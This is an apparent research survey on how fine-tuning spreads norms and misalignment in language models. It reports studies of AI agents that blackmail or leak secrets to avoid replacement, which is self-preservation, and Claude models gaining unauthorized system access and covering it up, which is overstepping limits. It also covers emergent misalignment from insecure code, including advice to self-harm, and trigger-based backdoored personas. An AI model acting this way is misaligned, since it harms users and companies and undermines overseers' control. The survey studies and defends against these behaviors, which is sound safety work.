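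Li and colleagues illustrated this with cheese. Their conversations showed an assistant with certain tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these tastes because they like things that are cheap and easy to find, because they like things associated with America, or simply because they like those cheeses. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the tastes by a preference for affordable things and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

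The copies ended up with different values. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas that the conversations never mentioned, such as art, transportation and fashion. The other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues also tested models trained on the documents but then given only ordinary instruction training, without the cheese conversations. These models showed the values less strongly, so the cheese conversations had strengthened the values even in opinions about art and politics.

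A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model has to infer what kind of assistant it is, and that the documents about affordability leave it with the probabilities in the second column. The third column gives the chance that each kind of assistant would express the tastes in the conversations. Multiplying the two columns and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the last column:

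| Kind of assistant | Probability after the documents | Chance of the cheese answers | Probability after the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values affordability | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Values America | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

The conversations make both values more likely but don't change the ratio between them, because both predict the same tastes. Affordability was nine times as likely as pro-American values before the conversations and remains so afterwards. With the other set of documents, pro-American values would be nine times as likely after the same conversations. The numbers are invented, and fine-tuning may not work anything like this calculation. But the calculation does fit both results, since the documents determined which value the model learned and the conversations strengthened it.

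### The reason selects the neighborhood

The cheese experiment suggests an answer to a problem that moral edits left open. When a model comes to approve of a lie told out of kindness, which of its other judgments should change depends on why the lie is right. A single edited sentence doesn't give a reason, but a collection of documents can, and that reason then influences which other judgments change. If the documents justify the lie by its good effects, we might expect the model to judge well-meant thefts less harshly too. If they explain it as a special exception for kindness in conversation, the model's judgments of those thefts should stay much the same.

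A developer has some freedom to decide which ideas count as neighbors of a norm, and can use it to make a change broad or narrow. Facts don't allow this choice. If Rome moves to France, the Colosseum moves too, whatever the developer intended, because it is in Rome. The freedom with norms is probably greatest for matters like cheese, where earlier training hasn't strongly shaped the model's answers. A reason that conflicted with much of that training might have less influence.

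### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In a set of scenarios called agentic misalignment, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger, so behaving well requires it to accept being replaced.

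The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were simple conversations with one question and one answer, with no email and no tools. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on demonstrations that included written reasoning about the spec, a method based on one called deliberative alignment. These are the percentages of runs in which the models did something harmful:

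| Model | Before | Demonstrations with written reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations the models needed. Without them, Qwen2.5-32B needed roughly 40 times as many demonstrations to do about as well. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many when the demonstrations had no written reasoning, and about 10 times as many when they included it.

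The documents' advantage may shrink with more demonstrations. When Li and colleagues increased the demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, training with written reasoning left Qwen3-32B with almost no misbehavior, with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to separate the two methods. A harder test might still show a difference, but a developer with enough good demonstrations may not need the documents.

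### Rules, reasons and subrules

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more weight on values and judgment. One argument for giving reasons is that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't mention. An argument for explicit rules is that values may be too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and a longer list of rules would cover more of those situations.

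Li and colleagues compared these approaches with three specs that shared the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values and motives behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. The researchers used the same amount of training data for each spec.

Reasons and subrules both reduced misbehavior in the email scenarios compared with bare rules. The clearest difference between them was in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. These are the percentages for models trained on each spec:

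| Model | Bare rules | Rules with subrules | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

A bare rule gives a model little guidance on how to interpret it. A rule against disrupting the company's work could seem to justify blackmail if a shutdown would disrupt that work. Once the model has learned what the rule is for, that reading is harder to defend. But subrules helped too, so part of the benefit of adding reasons may come from giving the model more detail of any kind. The results come from one family of models and one kind of dilemma, which is a narrow basis for deciding how to write a constitution.

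### Training close to the test and far from it

The email scenarios had been a practical problem for Anthropic, because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the company dealt with this. They think the main cause was that almost all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools, so when the model had to act alone in a dramatic situation, it relied on what it had learned from its original training text about how AIs behave in stories. In support of this, they found that the model sabotaged a rival's research more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

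Their first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas very like the ones in the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had a chance to misbehave and didn't take it. This had surprisingly little effect. They then produced new answers with a temporary system prompt that encouraged the model to think about its ethical position, and removed that prompt before training. The table shows the average rate of misbehavior across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

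| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant behaved well in all of the transcripts about similar dilemmas, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from how it explained itself. These explanations were part of the visible answer, since the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning. It is less clear that the reasons themselves caused the difference. The most effective system prompt also called for openness, opposition to deception, and leaving final decisions to humans, so the better transcripts may have expressed more norms as well as more reasons.

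The last row of the table is the strongest evidence that a norm can spread to situations very different from those in training. In that dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, suggests ways to speed up approvals, and says that the decision belongs with the people responsible for the grid. Nobody threatens to shut the assistant down, and it has no opportunity to blackmail anyone. Training on this dataset still reduced misbehavior as much as training on a dataset 28 times the size that contained dilemmas like those in the tests.

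The topic alone did not produce this effect. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, hardly better than with no training. When they instead left out a step that improved the users' questions, the rate was only 2%.

Training on the advice also improved the model's behavior in a separate automated audit that covered many other kinds of misconduct. The model's overall score for misaligned behavior was better than after either amount of training on dilemmas like those in the tests. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained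 on them. Training close to a test can therefore make the test useless as a warning sign without fixing the underlying problem.

### Documents and stories about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues next tried synthetic document fine-tuning, the method that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts. They generated blog posts, podcast transcripts and other texts that discussed the constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. They trained the model on these, then gave it only a short course of general chat training that taught no particular norm. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

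Many of the stories showed an AI handling an ordinary but difficult conversation, with a narrator describing how it set boundaries or coped with criticism. None was specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues hoped that a character with good "mental health" would behave well in other ways, as a psychologically healthy person might. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are not sure that the psychological content mattered, since any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked just as well.

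More superficial variety also helped. In one experiment, the researchers kept the requests from their reinforcement learning data the same but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model did not need. Misbehavior in the tests fell faster with these additions, perhaps because the training tied good behavior less closely to plain chat.

### Documents that did not carry over

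OpenAI had less success. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Researchers had generated these documents, about AIs that choose well or badly in fictional scenarios, to see whether a model would come to behave like the AIs it read about. In OpenAI's test, one copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training in mathematics, coding and similar subjects.

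On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the copy that had read about well-behaved AIs did best and the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did worst. On more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both copies did as well as or better than the one that had read neither. When the models worked as agents, the copies did not differ significantly on average. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did best. OpenAI suggests that reading about the subject may have made it more salient to the models, however the AIs in the documents behaved.

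OpenAI's documents did include the AIs' reasons for their choices, so adding reasons is not enough to make a norm spread. Other differences could explain why Anthropic's results were better. OpenAI's documents all described one type of fictional scenario, whereas Anthropic used many types of text about a detailed constitution for a named assistant. OpenAI also left out all safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the models never saw the demonstrations that Li and colleagues found important.

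The later training also differed. Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior. OpenAI's later training rewarded correct answers to technical problems. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which used documents to teach compassion for animals, the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. A norm taught through documents may last only if later training supports it.

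*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to adapt Li and colleagues' method to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It found that fine-tuning on demonstrations, in the form of chats, instilled the desired traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

### Why such training still often fails

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which sets out the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

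The two accounts can be reconciled, because a method can generalize well at its best while most attempts generalize poorly. Kutasov and colleagues report failures of their own, such as 10,000 examples of good behavior that barely changed the model's conduct in nearly identical dilemmas. Their best results came after they had tried many versions of the data and kept the ones that worked. Choosing data by its test scores also somewhat inflates those scores, although this affects the separate audit less.

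A norm can also spread to many situations without reaching those of a different kind. The blackmail tests involve a model protecting itself or its goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It attributes them partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model could learn to accept being shut down and still do harm to finish a task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use.

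Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests covered a limited set of failures and that their methods might work less well on more capable models. Their experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, while Lindsey wrote about problems in much newer models.

### Norms and facts taught by the same method

Documents seem to be a good way to teach a model its norms, as they are for implanting facts. Kutasov and colleagues turned their documents into conversations in which a user asked about the assistant's values and the assistant replied with the same information. Models trained on the original documents did better than models trained on the conversations at recalling the constitution and not inventing things about it. The researchers suggest that models are used to absorbing information from documents, whereas a chat could also teach a model that the assistant tends to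 make things up about the subject. On open-ended questions about values, the models trained on documents did only slightly better.

Documents can be enough to get a model to use a new fact. Slocum and colleagues' models used a false oven temperature in code and budgets without any demonstrations of how to do so. Documents alone also had some effect on norms, but Li and colleagues got much better results when demonstrations followed. This makes sense because a model can know what a norm requires without acting on it. A model that knows bakers use 450°F has most of what it needs to write correct oven code for that imaginary world, but one that knows an assistant should accept being replaced may still resist when someone tries to replace it.

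Training a model on documents about its own norms can also make those documents true. A text that describes Claude as honest becomes more accurate if training on it makes Claude more honest, whereas a text about baking at 450°F stays false however many models train on it. This may allow a norm to take hold where a comparable false fact would conflict with everything else the model has learned. But a description of a well-behaved AI still conflicts with the many stories in which AIs behave badly, just as a false law of gravity conflicts with the rest of physics.

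Kutasov and colleagues checked whether their models had merely memorized the constitution. Models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often, which suggests that conduct improved along with knowledge of the norms. However, the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved knowledge and conduct separately.

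The researchers also found that the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. This gap has no obvious equivalent for ordinary facts. The models had learned the norms partly as facts about a character called Claude, without fully identifying with that character. The gap remained after the researchers added demonstrations of good answers, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

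## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behavior broadly

Developers who train a model toward good character often find that it improves mainly in situations similar to the training data. Bad behavior can spread much farther, even from training that seems to have little to do with character. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they also became hostile, dishonest and reckless in conversations about other subjects. They called this emergent misalignment ("misalignment" means behavior that conflicts with human values). *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

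### The insecure code experiment

In each training example, a user asked for help with a programming task and the assistant replied with code that had a security flaw. The user hadn't asked for a flaw, and the assistant didn't mention it. The researchers then asked the trained models open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck or what their one wish would be.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts results in which the models told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get cash, and argued for wiping out humanity. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model built for programming.

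In most later studies, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. By this measure, even an affected model usually gives acceptable answers. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) cites misalignment rates of about 4% for a later experiment with deliberately bad code and below 10% for some open models trained on bad advice about extreme sports.

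The original experiment had two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe and reuse:

| Dataset | User's request | Assistant's answer | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | A coding task | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes, on many subjects |
| Secure | A similar coding task | Secure code | Almost none |
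| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course | The same insecure code | Almost none |

The secure dataset shows that training on code isn't enough to cause the effect. The educational dataset is more informative because its answers are identical to the insecure ones. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational dataset wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. They had learned the narrow behavior but showed no broad change on ordinary questions.

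Betley and colleagues attribute the difference to the innocent reason the educational data give the assistant for writing the code. In the original data, the assistant seems to be secretly harming its user. So the effect depended on the apparent intent behind the code, not just on its subject or flaws. This fits the idea that training changes the model's persona.

The requests in the educational control give an innocent reason for the code, but they also contain wording that ordinary questions lack, so a model could learn to misbehave only when it sees such wording. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by placing the usual questions inside a request about preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while copies trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o trained on the educational data gave them only 0.3% of the time.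 The innocent reason therefore seems to have prevented nearly all of the spread in GPT-4o, but to have partly hidden it in GPT-4.1.

### Other narrow datasets

Models trained on insecure code often give confused answers to general questions, or answer them with code, which makes broad misalignment hard to study. Turner, Soligo and colleagues therefore built datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Training on these datasets produces more misalignment than training on insecure code, and the answers are more coherent. They also produced broad misalignment with a single rank-one adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA update, which can change a layer's output in only one direction.

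A language model usually writes such datasets, so some of the spread might come from patterns in that model's writing. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by taking chemistry questions from a website where people vote on each other's answers. They trained one copy of a model on the most upvoted answers and another on the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some. A change in tone and format alone may have slightly weakened the model's earlier safety training.

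### Why a narrow change is hard to learn

Training a model on bad medical advice could change its behavior only in medicine or more generally. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that training finds the general solution much more easily. Zhang and colleagues explain that this argument rests on measures of efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the training data with a small change to the weights, and a stable one keeps working if the weights shift slightly. The general solution may be simpler because the model already represents many kinds of harmful advice. For the narrow solution, training would also have to teach the model to limit the change to medicine.

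Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely the narrow and broad changes go together. They trained five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, varying the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. For each trained model, they compared the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the rate on another topic, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two rates were related by

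$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ is how far the other topic moves on this scale for each unit the training topic moves.

For each pair of topics, the results from all five models fell close to one line. The line for medicine and home repairs explained 97% of the variation. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less accurate, explaining a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice. The pattern still supports Soligo and colleagues' argument, because most changes to the training moved a model along the line instead of off it. Training a model less reduced the spread, but mainly because the model learned less of the target behavior.

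LoRA (which restricts the form of the update) and weight decay (which keeps the weights small) are two standard ways of restraining training, and both made little difference. In one Qwen model, neither changed any slope by more than 0.13.

Changing where in the model the training happened worked better. Mukherjee and colleagues updated only three layers at a time. For medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they updated the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated the last three. To see what this means, suppose that both lines have $\alpha = -1$, a number invented for the example, and that both models give unsafe medical advice 84% of the time. The rates for home repairs would be

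$$\Phi(-1 + 0.63) = \Phi(-0.37) \approx 36\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Phi(-1 + 0.37) = \Phi(-0.63) \approx 26\%$$

Training only a model's last layers limits the spread of unsafe advice somewhat but doesn't stop it. It didn't limit the spread of sycophancy at all. Models trained to flatter users about legal questions flattered them about finance and sports at nearly the same rate, whichever layers the researchers trained.

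Zhang and colleagues tested whether varying the learning schedule, which sets how large the updates are at each stage of training, could limit how far fine-tuning changes a model's other behavior. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules. No run learned the advice as well as the others while behaving notably better on unrelated questions. This is only weak evidence that a model can't learn the advice without behaving worse elsewhere, since they varied one setting in one model.

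The topics in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests are also fairly similar, since medicine, cooking and home repairs are all things people ask for practical advice about. Going from bad medical advice to bad cooking advice is a much smaller change than going from insecure code to praising violence.

### Harmless data that changes a whole outlook

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) reports that training data that look harmless can also change a model's behavior broadly. In one experiment, the training examples had a user ask for the name of a bird and the assistant give an outdated name from the work of the naturalist John James Audubon. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) recounts that GPT-4.1 then took on a 19th-century persona that affected much more than bird names. The effect was much weaker in an open model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

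Another of their datasets had 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. None of the answers was harmful by itself. The questions all asked for an unusual answer format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. The trained model behaved normally unless a question asked for that format. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked for the format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions.

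In both experiments, the model seems to infer the new behavior from many clues. Liking Wagner implies very little about someone's politics, but 90 such details together point to one person, whose other traits the model knows from its original training. When a change to a fact spreads, it spreads to what that fact implies, whereas in these experiments the new behavior depends on what would explain the training answers.

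In other cases, the model has no obvious character to infer. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 conversations about unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. They trained another copy on 200 correct, harmless answers that mentioned things like manure and stool samples. Among the coherent answers to the standard questions, 5.9% were misaligned after the training on tastes and 4.5% after the training on manure. Other researchers have sometimes found similar rates after training on harmful data.

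Such results make a small amount of misalignment hard to interpret. People with odd taste in music aren't usually malicious, so it seems unlikely that the model is simply inferring a malicious character from the data. Unusual data of any sort may undo some of a model's earlier safety training. Gupta and colleagues recommend including harmless but unusual data as a control, because comparing the model only with its version before fine-tuning can't separate this effect from that of harmful content.

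### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization and that the training data largely determine where it appears. On their account, a question is more likely to get a harmful answer if the model before fine-tuning represents it similarly to the requests in the training data.

The researchers tested this with 822 real requests people had made to chatbots, chosen because a model could plausibly answer each one harmfully. Before any harmful training, they recorded the model's activations for each request and measured how far these were from its average activations for the training requests. They then trained the model on insecure code or bad advice and had a judge score how evil its answers to the 822 requests were.

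Requests closer to the training data got more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evil scores averaged $-0.73$ across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with $-0.07$ before the fine-tuning. However, Li, Dai and colleagues sorted the requests by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which smooths out differences between individual requests. They also chose the layer that gave the best result for each model, although many other layers gave a similar pattern.

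Another possible explanation is that some requests are more open-ended than others. A request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request for a translation, and open-ended requests tended to be closer to the three datasets of bad advice. They didn't tend to be closer to the insecure code dataset, so open-endedness can't explain the whole relationship.

The format of the data also mattered. In one example converted from conversation to code, the model writes a short function that returns a sentence saying it likes out-of-tune recorder solos, instead of saying so directly. Across the converted datasets, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the conversational ones. The similarity account predicts this, because the standard questions are conversational.

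Li, Dai and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with models that had not been fine-tuned but were told to be evil. The instructed models were more evil on average, but their behavior showed no consistent relationship with distance. If fine-tuning had given the models the same general evil character as the instruction did, both groups should have shown similar patterns.

This is good evidence that the data affect where misalignment appears, but similarity between requests can't explain why it appears at all. The secure code dataset had the same kind of requests as the insecure one and caused almost no misalignment. The harmful tendency must therefore come from the answers, though the requests may influence how strongly it shows up elsewhere.

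The account also explains little of the effect of small changes in wording. Li, Dai and colleagues added random tokens to the standard questions or rephrased them without changing their meaning. The models' answers varied a lot, but distance hardly predicted the variation. A more complex predictor, fitted to the trained model's earlier answers, did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. Because it needs those answers, it is less useful to a developer who wants to know the risk before training.

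### Uneven effects across questions

Zhang and colleagues studied the same unevenness with a larger set of questions, including 1,414 of the kind people commonly ask chatbots. The model's activations for a question before the narrow training predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterward. Answers to some questions are apparently more vulnerable than others even before the harmful training begins.

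Part of this vulnerability may come from pretraining. The misaligned models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained to be a safe assistant. Narrow training may therefore bring back some of this earlier behavior by weakening the later safety training, much like the drift that Hunter and colleagues measured.

But the original model's habits can't be the whole explanation, because training on bad financial advice and training on insecure code don't affect the same questions to the same degree. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both the original model and the new data matter.

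Domingues and colleagues provide a stronger test of how much the harmful content matters. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets, 12 of which had a control with the same requests but good answers. The harmful datasets increased misaligned behavior by an average of 0.233 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result. The average change for the controls was $-0.023$, so the requests and fine-tuning itself did almost nothing on their own. Ordinary good answers are close to what the model would have written anyway, so training on them changes little. This result is therefore compatible with those from odd tastes and manure.

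One control, secure code, did cause problems in Ministral-3-14B, which scored 0.275 after training on it. Secure code was also the only control that didn't reuse the requests from its corresponding harmful dataset, so some of that model's response to insecure code may come from training on code in general.

### How the judge affects the score

Most of these results depend on a judge model and a cutoff. Gupta and colleagues scored the same sets of answers several times, changing only the judge and whether borderline scores counted as misaligned. These are the resulting rates, in percent:

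| Training data | Judge | Borderline scores count | Borderline scores don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | GPT-4o mini | 42.0 | 26.9 |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 8.0 |
| Manure and similar subjects | GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Manure and similar subjects | GPT-5 mini | 7.2 | 5.2 |

The rate for unpopular tastes ranges from 3.7% to 12.9%, even though the model's answers are the same. The borderline rule matters so much because the judge often gives a score of exactly 30, which is the cutoff. Gupta and colleagues suggest averaging all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by probability. This average seldom falls exactly on the cutoff, and for the legal questions it gives a rate of 32.7% under either rule. Different judges can still produce different rates, so percentages from two papers may not be comparable.

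The judges are also imperfect substitutes for human raters. When Li, Dai and colleagues rated 200 answers by hand, their ratings correlated with the judge's at about 0.6.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable. Domingues and colleagues had two judges from different companies score every answer, and both judges ranked the eight models in the same order. The researchers also tried 15 combinations of cutoffs, and no model moved more than one place.

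### Eight kinds of misbehavior

A single rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehavior have spread. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, that measures eight kinds separately: deception, sycophancy, discrimination, hallucination (making things up), abusive content, dangerous content, hostility to human control, and help with weapons of mass destruction. It has 3,202 test items, compared with the eight questions that many studies use. For each dataset, they removed items on the same subject as the training data, so that bad medical advice from a model trained to give it wouldn't count as spread.

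If a model shows behavior $b$ at a rate of $r_b$ before training and $r'_b$ afterwards, its score is

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r'_b - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

This is the share of the possible increase that happened. A rise from 60% to 80% scores $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$, and so does a rise from 0% to 50%. The formula makes very different behaviors comparable, but it can make a modest rise look large when the behavior was already common. This mainly affects deception, because the original models already deceived in 40% to 70% of the test scenarios.

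Averaged over the eight models, those fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on the original eight questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Those fine-tuned on incorrect mathematics also scored zero on these questions, while their deception score rose by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same score on the original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior.

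The eight kinds still tended to rise and fall together. After Domingues and colleagues removed the average differences between datasets, one dimension accounted for 77.5% of the remaining variation, and all eight kinds contributed to it in the same direction. Deception and help with weapons followed it least closely. So "misalignment" describes something these models have in common, though a single rate misses important differences.

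The increase varied widely between models. Averaged over all datasets, it was 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's increase may partly reflect a loss of ability, since its results on standard tests fell by 6.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect that their LoRA updates had less effect on Qwen because the updates left much of its unusual architecture untouched. So neither result clearly measures how easily that model's norms change.

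### Compared with a factual ripple

Narrow fine-tuning differs most obviously from a factual edit in how far its effects spread. The effects of a factual edit follow logically from one another, but no chain of reasoning leads from a flaw in a program to the view that AI should wipe out humanity. The two kinds of change differ less inside the model. Qin and colleagues found that factual edits tended to affect answers that used the weights in a similar way, and Li, Dai and colleagues found that misalignment was stronger for requests with similar activations. In both cases, similarity inside the model predicts the spread better than logic would.

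Changes to facts and norms also differ in how consistently they appear. A successful edit that places Rome in France should change the model's answer about where the Colosseum is every time, though weight editors often fail to achieve this. Emergent misalignment usually makes bad answers more likely but not certain. If a model gives bad answers 5% of the time, a developer who asks each question once could easily miss the problem, even though the bad answers can come up in conversations on almost any subject.

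Some factual edits also have very broad effects, but mostly of a different kind. The damage from Wang and colleagues' ROME edits looked like a general breakdown. By contrast, the harmful datasets in Domingues and colleagues' study lowered scores on standard tests by only 1.4 percentage points on average, so most of those models had changed their behavior without losing much ability. Slocum and colleagues' false law of gravity affected even estimates about distant planets, but physics connects those estimates to the law.

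The closest factual equivalent may be emergent misalignment itself. Several of the datasets that cause it consist of wrong answers about subjects like science, cars and law, so training on them could be seen as an attempt to edit facts. But an assistant that gives someone wrong advice about their brakes is also doing harm. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts using documents that presented the claims as common knowledge, with no assistant misleading a user. To test whether the misalignment comes from the false claims or from an assistant misleading a user, researchers could teach one copy of a model false claims about cars through documents and another copy the same claims through an assistant's answers. They could then ask both copies an unrelated question, such as how to make money quickly.

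## The role of persona and context in how far a change spreads

Many of the broad changes described so far would make sense if training worked partly by changing which character the model plays. Changing one trait would then also bring in the character's other traits, wherever that character appears.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues state this view formally in their persona selection model. Pretraining teaches a model a probability distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about the assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each later training example pairs an input $x$ with an output $y$. It raises the probability of every hypothesis $h$ that predicts this answer and lowers the probability of those that predict the opposite, as in Bayes' rule:

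$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

The result is still a distribution over characters, so the prompt can shift it further. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting an AI assistant's behavior by asking what the assistant's character would do.

Here is the calculation for insecure code, with invented numbers. The third column gives the chance that each kind of assistant would add a security flaw that nobody asked for:

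| Kind of assistant | Probability before training | Chance of adding a flaw | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and careful | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Careless | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

A second example changes the best explanation from carelessness to malice, and a malicious assistant would also give cruel advice about money or marriage.

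In the online discussion of Marks and colleagues' post, one commenter objected that the theory would also have seemed to explain a model that stayed harmless, because far more programmers write insecure code through ignorance than through malice. The commenter wanted surprising predictions made in advance. Someone replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate, because the assistant inserts them for no apparent reason.

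They disagree about the third column of the table. If careless programmers added such flaws as often as malicious programmers do, carelessness would remain nine times as likely as malice after any number of examples. Researchers could settle the disagreement before training by asking the original model what sort of person would write each piece of code.

The calculation also overestimates malice, which it would make almost certain after thousands of examples, whereas models trained on insecure code still give mostly acceptable answers. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only this kind of updating. They also do not claim that the assistant is a single consistent character, or that its character explains everything the model does.

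### Internal features for misaligned characters

If training selects a character already present in the model, the model's activations should show signs of that character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for these signs in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a network called a sparse autoencoder to get about 2.1 million features, and found the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice or insecure code. Then they added each of these to the original model's activations and kept the ten with the most control over misalignment.

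The strongest of the ten features is called "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it is active when users try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a persona. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

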